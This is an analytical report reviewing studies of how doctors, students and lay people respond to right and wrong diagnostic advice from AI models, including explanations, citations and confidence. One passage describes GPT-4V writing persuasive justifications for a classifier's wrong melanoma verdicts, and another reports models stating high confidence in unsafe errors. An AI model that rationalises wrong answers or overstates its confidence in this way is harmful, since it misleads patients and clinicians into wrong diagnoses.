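| Verdict and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map as well | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs as well | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation as well | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a university news article about the study, gives the last row as "about 13%" and "about 21%". A calculation confirms that these are percentage points. With ten right verdicts and two wrong ones, the average change is (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12, or about 7.7 points, which matches the overall gain that Xu and colleagues report for this group.

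Most of the gain when the classifier was right, and most of the loss when it was wrong, came from the verdict alone. Adding the written explanation increased the gain by 4.8 points and the loss by 6.5 points. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, explanations would help lay people on average whenever the classifier was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3). At 83% accuracy, they clearly increased the number of correct answers overall. But most of the improvement from AI help came on harmless moles, not on melanomas.

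GPT-4V's explanation could not have been evidence for the diagnosis, because it was written to justify a diagnosis the classifier had already produced. In one case, the classifier had labelled a harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half", which is a standard warning sign of melanoma. It rarely invented features. More often, it described a faint or partial feature as if it met the medical criterion.

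The quality of the explanation mattered surprisingly little. Three dermatologists rated each explanation, and when the classifier was right, lay people did better with a poor written explanation than with a poor heat map or a poor set of similar photographs. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT News article by Zewe, reports that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, so the tone, rather than the reasons given, could account for some of the effect.

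### How physicians and students used the same explanations

Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of looking at photographs of skin diseases and typing up to three possible diagnoses. Wrong advice from the AI hardly changed their accuracy with any of the four displays, and the researchers conclude that the physicians resisted the AI's mistakes.

The data don't support a conclusion that strong. Without help, the physicians put the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy much. Each saw about 2.5 wrong suggestions on average. If they would have been as accurate without help on those cases as on the rest, wrong advice could have replaced a right answer fewer than 50 times across all 153 physicians. A physician's score also would not have changed if she replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

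The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. The students did not do the lay task, so their results cannot show that they fell between physicians and the public. One of the measures also mixes reliance with skill, because it classed people as deferential if they gave correct answers only where the AI was correct. A physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would have about a three in four chance of missing every case where the AI was wrong, and would then count as deferential. Students who knew less dermatology would tend to look more deferential for the same reason.

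The physicians' confidence is better evidence that they read the explanations differently. Without the AI, their confidence had almost no relation to their accuracy (a correlation of 0.08), but with written explanations the correlation rose to 0.49. Among lay people, explanations of wrong verdicts made confidence a worse guide to accuracy. In the Columbia article, Xu suggests that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, whereas for a less experienced user it "may become part of the evidence". This is plausible, but the lay people and the physicians did different tasks, so the study does not prove it. The physicians' caution also had a limit, since the share who deferred was 19 points higher when they saw the written explanation before making their own diagnosis.

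Zewe reports that clinicians did best with a prediction alone. Their accuracy rose about eight points more with it than with a written explanation, but a gap that size could easily be due to chance (P = 0.27).

### When explanations help experts

Early studies gave little reason to expect that explanations would make doctors more accurate. *Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) found that a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the diagnosis they were shown, but only three doctors took part. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), clinicians were more trusting and more confident when an image tool gave explanations, but not significantly more accurate. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a study of 457 clinicians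 by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. Showing the clinicians which parts of the X-ray the program had used did little to restore it.

Other experts have gained from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% on average when they saw only an image tool's diagnoses and 82.7% when they also saw its explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them improved and 20 got worse.

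Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, report a larger benefit. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the other three groups saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

| Format of GPT-4's advice | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' gain over no help (points) | Agreed with right diagnoses | Agreed with wrong diagnoses |
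|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (first place) | +2.5 | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning to one diagnosis | 80% | +12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. The list and the step-by-step reasoning were both around 200 words long, so length alone does not explain why radiologists agreed with far more wrong diagnoses when they saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options feels complete and discourages radiologists from looking for a sixth.

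The researchers attribute the benefit of step-by-step reasoning to radiologists being able to follow the steps and spot a false one. Radiologists did accept wrong diagnoses less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as when they saw only the diagnosis. More accurate advice may also explain some of the benefit. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it did not, and a single case can change a group's average by up to 5 points.

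Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this difference in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and the explanation were correct, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage. When they compared only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, it had no significant advantage, but this comparison excludes the cases where the format could matter most. The agreement figures also include radiologists who would have made the same mistake on their own, and the formats did not all fail on the same cases.

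The lay people in Xu and colleagues' study differed less from the radiologists than it first appears. On average, they too did best with written explanations, because the AI was usually right. When the advice was wrong, explanations lowered lay people's scores by a further 6.5 points but did not noticeably increase the radiologists' agreement with errors. The most likely reason is the radiologists' knowledge, as they had an average of 13.6 years' experience in medicine. How the explanations were produced may also matter. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning as it reached its own diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis might come with a visible flaw, whereas GPT-4V was given a verdict to justify. Settling this would take a new experiment in which experts and lay people read both kinds of explanation for the same cases, with more than a handful of wrong diagnoses.

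### Citations

A citation implies that a claim has a source somebody could look up, and readers can easily assume that somebody has. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment in which citations increased non-experts' stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random. Random citations carry no information about whether an answer is right, so this result isolates the effect of their appearance on stated trust, but not on decisions.

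In their own study, Chanda and colleagues made sure physicians read the sources. They built a system called CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and passes the most relevant text to a language model, Llama-4 Scout. Each of the 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each question, they saw CORA's answer and the passages behind it, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. Over the 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

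What the physicians did with CORA's advice depended heavily on how they had rated the passages.

| | At least one passage seemed to support CORA | No passage seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a wrong answer seemed to have support, physicians abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the share who kept their answer is wide, from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign the support at random. Physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so the support they perceived may have been a result of believing the answer rather than a cause. The plausibility of some wrong answers may also explain both why they came with relevant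 passages and why physicians accepted them. No group saw CORA's answers without citations.

Chanda and colleagues suspect that physicians mistook relevant citations for proof. In the invented case of the man with flank pain, a model might cite a guideline stating that kidney stones often cause blood in the urine. The passage would be genuine and relevant, but it would not rule out an aneurysm. Citations could be more persuasive in ordinary use than in the study, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks.

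The physicians had some reason to rely on the citations. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them thought the citations supported its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But a minority of the answers that seemed supported were still wrong, and the physicians had no other sign of which ones.

The same counts give CORA's accuracy on its own. The physicians' first answers were wrong in 215 decisions and right in 521. CORA was right in 171 of the 215 and wrong in 48 of the 521, so it was right in 171 + 473 = 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The physicians who used it finished with 608 right answers, so they would have scored higher by accepting all its suggestions.

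Physicians missed 61 correct answers by rejecting CORA's correct suggestions and lost 17 by giving up their own correct answers when CORA was wrong. They also dropped six correct answers that CORA had agreed with, but kept 31 by resisting its errors. Even when no passage seemed supportive, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disagreements where either it or the physician was right, yet physicians abandoned their own answer in only 19 of them. In this study, physicians lost more correct answers through underreliance than through overreliance. However, multiple-choice questions suit a language model, and the count does not weight mistakes by how harmful they are.

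### Confident wording

Readers are more confident in an answer that sounds sure. Steyvers and colleagues isolated this effect by having three models write that they were sure, somewhat sure or not sure of the same answer. Readers' confidence fell at each step from sure to not sure, for all three models and both kinds of question.

When the models wrote in their usual style, readers could barely tell which answers were right. They rated a right answer above a wrong one about 59% to 60% of the time. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time, so the prose left out useful information about how likely each answer was to be right.

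To estimate the effect of better wording, Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal probability. With those responses, readers' confidence better matched whether the model was correct, but their own answers did not improve. Most readers knew too little to find a better answer. Readers chose the model's answer 82% of the time, and when they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. A warning that an answer is uncertain is more useful to someone with another source of information, such as a doctor with an ultrasound machine.

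Newer models can still sound too sure. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that current models' confidence exceeded their accuracy on average. The models were underconfident on the easiest tasks and most overconfident on hard ones, where readers most need a warning. Reasoning models gave more finely graded estimates.

Medical answers from older models had the same problem. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the models rated their confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher for most of the errors that mattered for safety (61.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 93.8% for GPT-4o mini and 100% for Grok). Maximin Lange, a researcher at King's College London, describes a similar pattern in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). Lange's team saw models give the same confidence score to a patient from an unfamiliar setting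 as to a textbook case.

People do not easily correct for this on their own. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 British lay people 15 of an AI tool's verdicts on skin lesions, each with a score for how far to rely on it. The researchers varied what they told participants about the tool beforehand. Only one introduction reliably affected how closely trust in each verdict matched the tool's performance. That introduction was a warning that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the verdict. Trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases, but participants had little to learn from because they never found out which verdicts were wrong.

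### The cost of checking

Readers may also accept an answer because checking it takes time. Lange's opinion, based on experience, is that the mental effort of disagreeing with a fluent system "is considerable, especially in a busy shift". Chanda and colleagues told participants not to look anything up, as did Steyvers and colleagues, so their experiments on citations and wording cannot test this explanation.

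Doctors could check a model's answers less as the model improves, because each error takes longer to find. Suppose a check takes three minutes and always exposes an error. If the model is wrong in one case in five, a doctor who checks every answer finds an error every 15 minutes of checking, on average. If it is wrong in one case in 50, she finds one every two and a half hours, and she may reasonably conclude that most checks are a waste of time.

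The value of a check depends on the chance of an error multiplied by the harm the check would prevent. A bedside ultrasound for the man with flank pain takes minutes and could save his life, so it is worth doing even if the model is very rarely wrong. A doctor who bases how much they check on the model's overall record will skip this scan along with the unnecessary checks.

Saving time cannot be the whole explanation. The students in Skitka's study followed false instructions even though checking took only a glance. CORA made physicians rate every passage before they went on, so they could not save time by skipping the sources. They still gave up correct answers in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed to have support. The only sources they could check were passages that CORA had selected.

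## What doctors do when the model's diagnosis is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2026) tested how wrong advice changes diagnoses in a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, a recommendation from GPT-4o for each vignette. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to the trial's registration, reproduced in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

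| | Unaltered advice | Errors planted in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 (95% CI 8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice accuracy | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 (95% CI 10.0 to 26.6) |

The reasoning score depends heavily on the final answer. Under the registered scheme, the most accurate leading diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9. Every other item, such as a finding that supports a diagnosis or a sensible next test, earned at most 1. An earlier plan, in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), would have given the leading diagnosis only 2 points. The trial is therefore better evidence of whether physicians named the right disease than of how they reasoned.

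Both averages cover all six cases, so they understate the loss on the three with planted errors. If the errors did not affect the three clean cases, the loss on the flawed cases was twice the average, at about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top choice. These figures are estimates because Qazi and colleagues' headline results do not separate the flawed cases. The estimates would be too high if physicians who noticed an error then rejected good advice on a clean case.

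NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. If the other 30% never looked at its advice, it could not have misled them, and the loss on the flawed cases among those who did look would be nearer 40 points.

These losses combine any harm from bad advice with the missed benefit of good advice, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases. Suppose doctors working alone would diagnose 65% of such cases correctly, and good advice would raise that to 90%. Doctors who read the wrong advice and ignored it would still score 25 percentage points below the comparison group. A third group with no advice would have separated the two effects, but the trial had only two groups.

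### Would a colleague's mistake do the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raised a different objection to the trial. They argued that bad information from a colleague also misleads doctors, so the result doesn't necessarily show a bias specific to machines. If doctors give too much weight to machines in particular, a hospital might help by teaching them about the machine's failings. But if they give too much weight to any plausible opinion they read before forming their own, the timing of the advice matters more.

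*Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested how doctors respond to the same wrong advice when it is labeled as coming from an AI system or from a human. The experiment took place before doctors had language models to consult. 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine reviewed eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had produced all the advice, but half of the design attributed it to an AI system and half to an experienced radiologist. Every participant received wrong advice on two of the eight X-rays.

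Wrong advice sharply lowered physicians' accuracy, whether or not it was labeled as coming from an AI, and the label made no significant difference. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from an AI, but it affected their diagnoses just as much. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians misdiagnosed both cases in which they received wrong advice. Gaube and colleagues call these physicians susceptible, but some of them might have missed both diagnoses without any advice, and the study had no unadvised group for comparison.

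The experiment supports Zwaan and colleagues' objection, but it tested short readings of X-rays. A language model can add a page of fluent reasons, and doctors can question a colleague in ways they can't question a printed suggestion. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison with a language model's full answer to know whether the label still makes no difference.

Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study of patients with acute respiratory failure included the missing comparison by measuring clinicians' accuracy before they saw any AI predictions. Compared with that baseline, accuracy rose by 4.4 points with a standard model's predictions and explanations and fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model's predictions, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023). The explanations gave clinicians a chance to notice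 the bias because they highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, as University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) made a similar comparison using a language model's own mistakes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only a random subset. From the consultations where the suggestions stayed hidden, the researchers could measure how often doctors reached the assistant's wrong diagnosis without having seen it.

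When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched one of its suggestions in 55.8% of consultations if the suggestions were visible and 38.8% if they were hidden. More than two-thirds of the agreement with visible wrong suggestions would therefore have happened anyway, because doctor and assistant were working from the same misleading conversation. The remaining 17 percentage points are the best estimate of how often seeing the suggestions led doctors to adopt a wrong one, but with so few doctors the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.09). Overall, doctors still included the right diagnosis among their top three more often with the assistant.

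### Trusting a label over the results

A doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis may have no evidence against it at the time. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors such evidence. The participants, who said they were doctors and joined through an online survey platform, imagined treating 60 fictitious patients for a rare disease with an unproven drug. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered.

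The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the drug did nothing. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

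| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: average rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The doctors' own choices made the truth harder to discover. They gave the working drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, leaving only about three untreated for comparison. But they gave the useless drug to about 11 of the patients labelled less sensitive and left about 19 untreated. The treated and untreated patients in this group recovered equally often, apart from chance differences, which would not have misled 118 doctors in the same direction. The doctors still gave the useless drug an average rating of 47.

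Part of this mistake may have nothing to do with AI. The ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered in both experiments. Many doctors may have reported that figure without subtracting the percentage who would have recovered anyway. That would not explain why the ratings were about 20 points lower for the other patients, who recovered just as often when treated.

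Vinas and colleagues also accept that following the labels might have been reasonable. The disease and the drug were invented, so the doctors had no knowledge of their own to weigh against the labels, and they could assume somebody had tested the system. A doctor treating pneumonia would have such knowledge. The experiment also had no group in which a human expert supplied the labels. In 2025 the researchers had found the same pattern among internet users, who were not explicitly told that the labels came from an AI. Doctors who thought the AI more reliable, or who had a better opinion of AI in general, did not follow the labels more closely. Both results fit the idea that people defer to an official-looking classification whatever its source.

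### When doctors resist or improve on bad advice

In some experiments, doctors seem to show much better judgement. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026), five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult endocrinology cases alone, then again after seeing the answers of PULSE, a language model that searches the medical literature. The specialists corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, and Huang and colleagues report that they rarely gave up a correct one when PULSE was wrong.

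The specialists had few correct diagnoses to give up in the cases that PULSE got wrong. PULSE put the right disease first in 47 of the 82 cases and missed it in the other 35. After reviewing its answers, each specialist was also wrong in 32 to 35 of those 35 cases, and so right in at most three. If the specialists rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis, they can't have started with many more than that. The primary care physicians in Xu and colleagues' skin-disease study also appeared to resist wrong advice when they had few correct diagnoses to give up.

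Huang and colleagues also let six other doctors, three of them residents, see PULSE's answers from the start. These doctors were right in 3 to 14 of the cases that PULSE missed and wrong in 6 to 20 of the cases that it got right. They therefore agreed with PULSE less than the doctors who answered alone first, both when it was right and when it was wrong. This is the opposite of what one would expect if answering alone first protects doctors from overreliance. But the two groups were made up of different people with different levels of experience, so the order of the steps may not be the cause.

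Doctors can also use poor advice without following it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The advice came from a program that compared each patient with similar past patients, not from a language model. The program did well on sepsis patients overall but poorly on complex cases, and the researchers used six of the complex cases. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

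Physicians who saw the program's single recommendation chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, clearly more than the 31.8% they would have reached by following it every time. Unaided physicians did so in 47.1%, and the difference between aided and unaided decisions could be due to chance (P = 0.077).

Physicians who saw an AI recommendation chose exactly that treatment in 26.8% of decisions, whereas unaided physicians chose it in 8.0%. The recommendation's influence was not significantly weaker when it was poor, which suggests some overreliance. But physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a plan with slightly more or less fluid or blood-pressure medication than it recommended. These similar plans were optimal far more often than plans that differed more. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation prompted physicians to reassess the patient, although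 only seven participants wrote that the AI had made them think harder.

A doctor can adjust a dose by one step, but can't choose a diagnosis halfway between a kidney stone and a leaking aneurysm. The closest option for the doctor in the emergency department would be to accept the stone as the most likely diagnosis and still order the ultrasound. That would protect the patient almost as well as rejecting the model's answer. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, a physician who did the same would have lost 18 points for the wrong diagnosis, or 9 if the reviewers thought that diagnosis reasonable, and gained at most 1 for ordering the test.

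### How much experience helps

Students know less than doctors, so they are less equipped to catch a mistake. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on the limits of AI and then one case. The students ranked their diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who had done worst on their own gained the most, but they also had the most room to improve. No comparison group reconsidered the case without the chatbot.

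Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful influence. Their evidence is that students who got better and students who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than students who did neither. But anyone who changed a ranking after reading the chatbot's answer could truthfully call it influential. The ratings show that students noticed the chatbot's effect on them, but not whether they could tell if it was helpful or harmful. The 26 students who got worse are firmer evidence that a chatbot can lead students away from a better answer.

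Experience seems to protect doctors somewhat. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, used an index in which a value above 1 means the AI misled clinicians towards the wrong diagnosis. The index was 1.4 for medical students, 1.2 for doctors with up to five years' experience, 1.1 for those with six to ten, and 0.9 for those with more. In *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, physicians who saw an AI's list were more likely to give a diagnosis from it than physicians who did not, and interns did so most often. Among attending physicians, the most senior group, the difference was not statistically significant.

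Even specialists have only limited protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in the mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, and moderately experienced ones did almost as badly as beginners, with their accuracy falling from 81.3% to 24.8%. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more years of experience were more accurate, but none of the traits they measured significantly predicted who would follow wrong advice.

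### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers who plant errors choose which cases the advice gets wrong, whereas a model's own errors tend to fall on cases that doctors also find hard. In Chanda and colleagues' data on dermatology questions, physicians who had not yet seen any advice were right in 473 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right (73%), but in only 48 of the 92 where it was wrong (52%). A doctor facing a natural error is therefore less likely to have started with a correct answer that the advice could change.

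Physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study scored 90.5% on their top-choice diagnosis when GPT-4o's advice was unaltered, which suggests that trained doctors using GPT-4o could usually diagnose these cases. An error planted in such a case can lower accuracy more than an average natural error, because more doctors would otherwise have been right. It may also be easier to catch, since the study's registration required errors that trained doctors should recognise, while a natural error about a rare disease might go unnoticed by every doctor.

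The trial also cannot show how much harm to expect in a clinic, because doctors in its flawed group saw errors in half of their cases. The strongest current models misdiagnose only a few per cent of common conditions when the facts are complete. If the estimated loss of 28 points per flawed case stayed the same, a model that was wrong in 2% of cases would lower the average reasoning score by about half a point (28 × 0.02), compared with 14 points at the trial's error rate.

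The loss per error would probably not stay the same, though. A doctor who spots one planted error may read the remaining recommendations more suspiciously, while a doctor who has seen hundreds of correct answers may stop checking. Both effects would make the trial understate how often doctors accept an error in practice. On the other hand, doctors in practice can revise a diagnosis when the patient returns with worse symptoms or a test contradicts it, which they can't do in a vignette.

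Planted errors may also differ in kind from the errors models make. Many of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' study were omissions, which are harder to notice than false statements. Advice written before the trial also cannot repeat a doctor's mistaken suspicion back to her, so content steering cannot occur.

These differences matter less when a trial compares two ways of presenting the same advice, because both groups face identical errors. Qazi's group later used planted errors this way to test warning signals with ChatGPT-5.1, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. To estimate how often doctors follow natural errors, researchers would do better to run the model in the comparison group without showing doctors its answers, as Cusacovich and colleagues did, and wait for it to make mistakes. If it is wrong in 2% of cases, collecting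 100 mistakes takes about 5,000 consultations.

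## Whether a doctor and a model together do better than either alone

A model that sometimes misleads doctors can still help them if they gain more from its right answers than they lose from its wrong ones. Goh, Gallo and colleagues tested this with 50 American physicians in late 2023 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. All of them could use their usual references, and half could also use GPT-4.

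The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with only references, an adjusted difference of 2 percentage points that could easily be due to chance (95% CI −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same vignettes, and it scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only references (95% CI 2 to 30). The doctors who had GPT-4 seemed to miss most of the benefit it could have given them.

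The scoring may account for part of that gap. Participants listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final diagnosis and the next steps. The final diagnosis was worth at most 2 points, and the findings up to 12. A language model writes something relevant in every box, so it could outscore a hurried doctor without naming more diseases correctly. The 16-point figure also comes from only 18 answers, from three runs on each of six vignettes.

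The doctors may never have seen the answers that scored 92%. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas 16 of the 25 doctors with GPT-4 used language models less than once a month or had never used one. A doctor who typed a vague question could have received a vague list, with no good advice to reject. Goh and colleagues suggest teaching doctors to write prompts or building tested prompts into hospital software.

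Later trials found that doctors do better with a language model than without one, but did not show that they outperform the model alone. *AI Consilium* (Bokov, Panin and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these trials. In 2025, Goh's group tested decisions about patient care rather than diagnosis. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors improved whether the model gave its opinion before or after theirs, but again they did not clearly beat the model. The physicians who used CORA on dermatology questions also improved, but their accuracy was about five points below CORA's own.

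### What the pooled studies found

The review closest to the question is *Human-large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, 2026). Bokov and colleagues summarise it together with another 2026 review, and write that clinicians with a language model did better on average than clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. Bokov and colleagues also warn of publication bias, the tendency for studies that find a benefit to be published more often. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), cite Wang and colleagues for the finding that a clinician and a model together did not reliably do better than the better of the two alone.

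In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, in medicine and many other fields. They measured effects in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone (95% CI 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower (95% CI 0.07 to 0.39) than the better of the person alone and the AI alone in each experiment.

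The results behind these averages vary widely. The researchers calculated I², the share of the variation between results that chance cannot explain, and found 93.8% for the comparison with people alone and 97.7% for the comparison with the better of the person or the model alone. A hospital therefore cannot use either average to predict its own result.

In October 2026, the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the studies, extracting 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (95% CI 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35 (95% CI 0.18 to 0.52). I² was 92.9% for the first comparison and 93.8% for the second. Only 171 results could be used for the second comparison, because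 most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage and included only peer-reviewed work, which tends to lag behind the newest models.

### Why it matters who is better alone

In the 2024 analysis, the combination did better than either alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The table compares three medical studies with two tasks from an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

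| Task | People alone | Together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignettes with GPT-4 (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Dermatology questions with CORA | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Choosing treatment in complex sepsis | 47.1% | 56.3% | 31.8% |

The gain in the sepsis row could be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to overrule a machine. That is plausible for the bird task, but the arithmetic at the start of this report provides an explanation that doesn't rely on their suggestion.

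A doctor with a model beats the model alone only if she overrules it rightly more often than she overrules it wrongly. Suppose she handles good and bad advice equally well, so that her RAIR and RSR both equal r. If M is the number of cases where only the model is right, and C the number where only the doctor is right, then she beats the model when

r > M / (M + C)

In the original 100 vignettes, M was 20 and C was 10, so the doctor needed an r above 0.67. With a better model, the doctor and the model might both be right on 73 cases, only the model on 22, only the doctor on 2, and neither on 3. The doctor alone would still score 75, but the model would score 95, and the doctor would need an r above 0.92.

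The doctor who accepted 90% of good advice and resisted half of the bad scored 88 with the old model, three more than the model scored alone. With the new model she scores about 94, one fewer than the model alone. She has lost no skill, and her patients are better off than before. She trails the model because she now has only two of its mistakes to correct and 22 chances to reject a correct answer.

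### The argument for taking the doctor out

Ezekiel Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and three co-authors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, a physician who tries to correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They think AI already matches or beats physicians at five tasks: gathering information from patients, forming a differential diagnosis, choosing tests, prescribing treatment according to guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to handle some clinical workflows alone by 2030, and maybe many.

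Two of the four, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have money at stake. Neal Khosla is chief executive of Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in the company and in OpenAI, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The other two are Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler.

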